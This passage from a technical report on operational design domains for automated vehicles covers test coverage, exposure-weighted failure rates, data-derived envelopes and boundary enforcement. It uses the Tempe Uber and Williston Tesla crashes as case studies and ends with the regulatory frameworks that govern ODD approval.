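The narrowest ODD supports the strongest claim about accepted certificates, because its silent failures do less than one-twentieth as much harm as those in the widest. But its 150 exits make it more dangerous overall than the middle option. The widest ODD has no exits, but snow causes about two-thirds of the harm from its silent failures, even though only 3% of the driving is in snow.

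Better planning could change the ranking. If weather forecasts let the operator call cars in before nine out of ten spells, the narrowest ODD would have only 15 exits, and its total would fall to about 1.4 units per 1,000 hours, the lowest of the three. The number of exits depends on how often conditions cross the boundary, not on how much driving the ODD excludes. An ODD that excludes night driving loses far more hours than one that excludes heavy rain, but the operator can avoid exits by scheduling cars to return before sunset.

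The table also leaves out the trips the car doesn't make. Adding snow to the middle ODD increases the total harm by 1.73 units over 30 hours of driving. If people would otherwise drive those 30 hours and cause more than 1.73 units of harm, the wider ODD is safer for the public, even though it makes the developer's record worse.

Rare conditions also take a long time to test. A developer who relied on ordinary driving would need about 33,000 hours on the road to collect 1,000 hours in snow.

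### Lists of conditions

The coverage figures above describe how much driving the ODD allows. A developer also needs to know how much of the ODD the evidence covers. The simplest measure is the share of listed conditions that appear in at least one test, but this can be very misleading because it ignores combinations of conditions. For example, tests in rain by day and on dry roads at night would cover both "rain" and "night", even if nobody had tested the car on a rainy night, when wet tarmac reflects headlights.

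If an envelope has ten attributes with four possible values each, four well-chosen tests can include all 40 values, but there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Hawkins and colleagues write that a coarse description misses differences that affect safety, while a fine one produces too many combinations to analyse.

Separate limits can also allow dangerous combinations. To illustrate how conditions interact, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that can drive through fog only in daytime, with at least 10 metres of visibility, at less than 60 mph. If a developer wrote these as three independent limits, the car could drive at 59 mph with 10 metres of visibility, even though it would need about 70 metres to stop. The speed limit has to depend on visibility, as it does in the calculations for Perception Simplex.

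### Weighting tests by exposure

Even a test set that includes every important combination can give the wrong failure rate if the proportions don't match those in actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program's accuracy would be 90.7%.

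The remedy is to weight each group's failure rate f by its share w of the real environment:

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose the robotaxi developer runs 1,000 tests in each of the three weather conditions and finds 2 failures in dry weather or light rain, 10 in heavy rain and 60 in snow. The raw failure rate is 2.4%. Weighting the rate in each condition by its exposure in the example gives 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.07 × 1% + 0.03 × 6%, or 0.43%. Testing only in dry weather or light rain would have given 0.2%, less than half the correct rate.

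Weighting can't compensate for a group with no tests, and if a common condition has only a few tests, each of those tests has a large effect on the result. The developer also needs the weights, which are harder to find for combinations than for single conditions. If heavy rain occurs in 10% of driving and darkness in 30%, heavy rain in darkness could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of driving. Multiplying the two gives 3%, but that is right only if heavy rain is equally likely in darkness and in daylight.

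Wiesbrock's method asks experts for less than a full table of probabilities:

1. They divide the ODD into features and classes, such as no wind, weak wind and strong wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case.
2. They estimate how often each class occurs on its own.
3. They describe the dependencies between features as functions with a few adjustable parameters, for example to make low temperatures more likely in winter.
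4. Algorithms combine these into a probability for every abstract test case, and testers draw their cases at random from the result.

Ideally, experts keep dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically and recommends making the model as fine as practical.

The method also tells a developer when to stop testing. Let p₀ be the highest failure rate that the customer will accept and p the lower rate that the developer expects. The number of tests needed is

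n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here z₁ limits the chance of rejecting a good system and z₂ the chance of accepting one that fails at rate p₀. Each is 1.645 if the chance it limits is set at 5%. If p₀ is one in 1,000 and p is half that, n is about 31,500. The formula used earlier for test miles would require only 3,000 tests without a failure, but a system with a failure rate of one in 2,000 would complete all 3,000 without failing 22% of the time. If p₀ is one in a million and p is again half that, n rises to about 31.5 million, which is why Wiesbrock recommends generating the tests in simulation.

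An average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If it misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people but one in 50 million dark-skinned people, and the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million. The train meets the requirement as written, though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group separately. Snow and heavy rain need their own limits for the same reason, because a good record in dry weather could hide a high miss rate in those conditions.

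Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on an automatic train, including the tracks, signals and weather. The evidence that it improves testing comes from earlier experiments, in which Wiesbrock reports that choosing combinations with even a rough statistical model worked much better than choosing them systematically. For a car, the method's main advantage may be that a reviewer can see and challenge the assumed exposures.

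### An envelope drawn from recordings

Experts sometimes don't know where the boundary should be. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded operation instead. In their method, each recorded combination of conditions becomes an anchor, and any new combination x gets a score for its closeness to that anchor. With a single condition, the score is

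aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

where xᵢ is the anchor and σᵢ is a width that depends on the spacing of the recordings. The scores combine into

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x))(1 − a₂(x))…

A combination that is one width from a single anchor scores 0.61, and one that is one width from two anchors scores 0.85. A combination counts as inside the ODD if its total score reaches a threshold.

The software uses held-out recordings to set the threshold. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly excluding ordinary operation, the software chooses a threshold that places a new recording from the same source outside the envelope at most 10% of the time. The developer can also supply examples that must stay outside, and the software then narrows the nearby kernels (the bell-shaped curves around the anchors) until all of these examples score low enough to be excluded.

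Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. At every threshold, more than 99% of the samples that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. Accepting every sample would have been right only 79% of the time for the first system and 74% for the second. But at the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, the method correctly classified only 59% of the samples inside the first ODD and 46% of those inside the second, because large parts of both ODDs were missing from the recordings.

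A simpler approach would be to use a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. A hull around tests at 30 km/h in heavy rain and 100 km/h on dry roads would include 65 km/h in moderate rain, even if nobody had tested those conditions. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the first system's ODD, the hull still accepted 55% of held-out points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied other points from the region as examples to exclude.

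This is a good way to draw E, the evidence envelope, but it can't find V, the validity domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. A car that had often driven on black ice without an accident would have ice inside its derived ODD. The method also removes duplicate recordings, so a thousand passes along the same street count no more than a single pass. The developer therefore needs exposures from elsewhere, for example from a model like Wiesbrock's.

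If a car stopped whenever it left the derived boundary, a 10% exclusion rate would be disruptive, since ordinary driving could trigger fallbacks up to a tenth of the time. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the score for graded warnings instead, which seems more practical. They present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a safety case, not as proof of safety by itself.

### Excluding known failures

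Developers can also use failures to set the envelope's boundary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits of their automated parking system with a decision tree, which separates safe simulated runs from unsafe ones by splitting them on one condition at a time. They aim to find dangerous cases that the original limits allowed.

That is sensible for finding problems, but it can make the evidence look better than it is. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 1,000 simulated runs, and a decision tree excludes a few combinations of speed, light and rain that account for 50 runs, including all 10 failures. The remaining 950 runs contain no failures. If they were a fresh sample, they would support a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the developer chose the boundary to exclude every failure, so the remaining runs provide much weaker evidence. With enough conditions to split on,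 a tree could isolate almost any failure in a tiny region, even one caused by a random software fault that could occur anywhere.

The developer can test the new boundary with runs that were not used to draw it. An exclusion is also more convincing if it has a physical explanation. Low sun plausibly blinds a camera, but there is no obvious reason why a car should be safe at 43 km/h and unsafe at 44. The car must also be able to recognise the excluded combination, or the exclusion will not change how it drives.

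Christensen and colleagues' method has a related limit. It guarantees a low score only at the examples the developer supplies, so the envelope may still contain an unsafe region that nobody has sampled.

### When sleet becomes snow

Hawkins and colleagues describe an agricultural robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot has no clear point at which to stop. A more exact definition helps only if the robot can measure the conditions it specifies.

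A car that cannot measure a condition directly can sometimes measure a substitute. In another of their examples, a car cannot measure rainfall directly, but its wiper sensor triggers fast wiping at a threshold below the ODD's rainfall limit. The car can therefore treat fast wiping as the boundary and stop early. They also suggest a margin for a drone whose limits are steady winds of 15 km/h and gusts of 20 km/h. The drone could use a single limit of 12 km/h instead, which is simpler to check and allows for measurement error.

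Each of these choices makes the enforced envelope smaller than the declared one, so the safety case should use the enforced boundary to calculate coverage and exits. If fast wiping begins at half the permitted rainfall, a car that stops when its wipers run fast may leave its enforced envelope several times as often as rainfall exceeds the written limit. An operator who counted exits from the written limit would underestimate the harm from interventions, which is the largest part of the total harm for the narrowest ODD in the example.

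### New cities and new software

The driving can change even when the ODD stays the same. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, therefore recommends defining a "target operating domain" alongside the ODD to describe where the vehicles will actually run.

Suppose the robotaxi service with the middle ODD moves to a city where heavy rain takes up 14% of driving hours instead of 7%. The car, its software and its ODD are unchanged, but the harm from silent failures nearly doubles, from 0.79 to about 1.48 units, because the same weakness now affects twice as many hours. Approval based on the first city's exposures therefore doesn't automatically apply in the second.

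Roads also change: a town might open a tram line or remove the markings from a junction, and an accident can divert motorway traffic onto a minor road. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios* advises that developers may need to monitor their scenarios and assumptions throughout the system's life. It gives the example of a car that operates in York inside the ring road, but whose scenarios exclude pedestrianised streets even at hours when vehicles may use them. If the council pedestrianises another street, both the car's map and its safety case need updating.

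A software update can move the other boundaries while D, the declared ODD, stays fixed. A better snow filter might enlarge C, the certifiable set, so that the car drives through showers that used to stop it. The car then refuses less often, but it also drives in conditions where the old software provided no evidence about accepted driving. The developer should check for silent failures in those newly accepted hours before treating the lower refusal rate as a gain.

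### Tempe: inside every declared limit

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Guajardo and colleagues later simulated this crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the limits that Uber had set. The car could drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, in any lighting and in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

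The car was inside all of these limits. It was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry city road with street lighting. Its radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the object's past movement and so failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". (The software could sometimes predict such a crossing, but only if it continuously recognised the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.)

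The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.

The car had enough room to stop. It was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled the object a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop at the system's maximum braking, allowing for the limit on how quickly braking could build up. A rule that treated any unidentified object in the next lane as something that might move sideways could have prevented the crash, though it would also have caused more needless braking.

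The NTSB named the safety operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Stricter enforcement of the ODD would have changed nothing. People cross roads between crosswalks in nearly every city, so this was a condition inside D that the designers had failed to provide for. Adding "no pedestrians outside crosswalks" to the ODD wouldn't have helped either, because the car could have detected that it was outside its ODD only by recognising such a pedestrian. Uber had to make the car handle these crossings or keep it off roads where they were likely.

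### Williston: a limit in the owner's manual

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, caused by relying too heavily on the automation.

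Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by slip roads and lorries don't turn across the carriageway. The highway near Williston wasn't such a road, but Autopilot worked there anyway. The car could have enforced the limit, since it already used satellite positioning, road data and a camera to determine what type of road it was on.

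The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), find a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. After the crash, Tesla changed its software so that the timing of warnings to drivers whose hands were off the wheel depended partly on the type of road. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. A later NTSB report on another fatal Tesla crash again listed risk assessment of the ODD as a safety issue.

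An enforced limit wouldn't necessarily have saved the Williston driver, who might have been just as inattentive while steering by hand, but it would have prevented a use that Tesla itself advised against. The two crashes therefore need different remedies. Tesla's boundary was in roughly the right place for Williston, and the car needed to enforce it. Enforcing Uber's limits would still have allowed the car to drive itself at Tempe, so the company needed a better account of what happens on ordinary city streets.

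### Who sets the boundary and who checks it

Developers generally choose their own ODDs. The main differences between standards and regulations lie in how much somebody else checks the choice.

UL 4600, an American standard published in 2020, describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have become best practice for these vehicles since then. The standard asks for independent assessment but sets no maximum accident rate. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

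Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer that wants approval for a fully automated vehicle must declare the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and a public approval authority assesses the system against that declaration. The regulation as adopted in 2022 covered only vehicles made in small series.

The UN's new rules for automated driving also depend on a declared ODD and a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what they require from manufacturers:

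- a safety management system
- virtual, track and road tests
- a safety case for the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into service

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's Japanese co-chair told the UN's vehicle forum in March 2026 that the draft relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft sets no single performance figure.

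This approach suits vehicles whose ODDs differ widely, since one test could hardly suit both a shuttle on a single street and a robotaxi in a large city. But it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement. An assessor who checked only that a car stayed within its declared limits would have found nothing wrong at Tempe. The assessor also has to ask which real conditions the declared limits leave out and how often the car will meet them. Monitoring after approval should help, because it can reveal conditions that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor anticipated. A draft guidance document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains the safety-case requirements and the events that manufacturers must report, without adding new obligations.

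The rules are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but they won't have the same force everywhere. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical texts under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the text under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

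The American vote doesn't by itself change American law. Federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, without government approval before sale. In its Tempe report, the NTSB criticised NHTSA's guidance for providing no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and noted that some states had written their own requirements. California's 2018 rules for driverless vehicles, for example, made manufacturers state the ODD and certify that the vehicle couldn't drive itself outside it. Autopilot had no such restriction at Williston, but California's rules didn't cover driver-assistance systems like it.

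A car may also need permission from several bodies whose rules don't match. Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix (2026), in *Type Approval for ADS*, analyse mismatches between vehicle approval and other regulations and propose using the ODD to connect them. For instance, an approval authority might accept a robotaxi in heavy rain, while a city's permit allows it only in light rain. The robotaxi must then observe the stricter limit, so its exits and coverage depend on the permit as well as the design.
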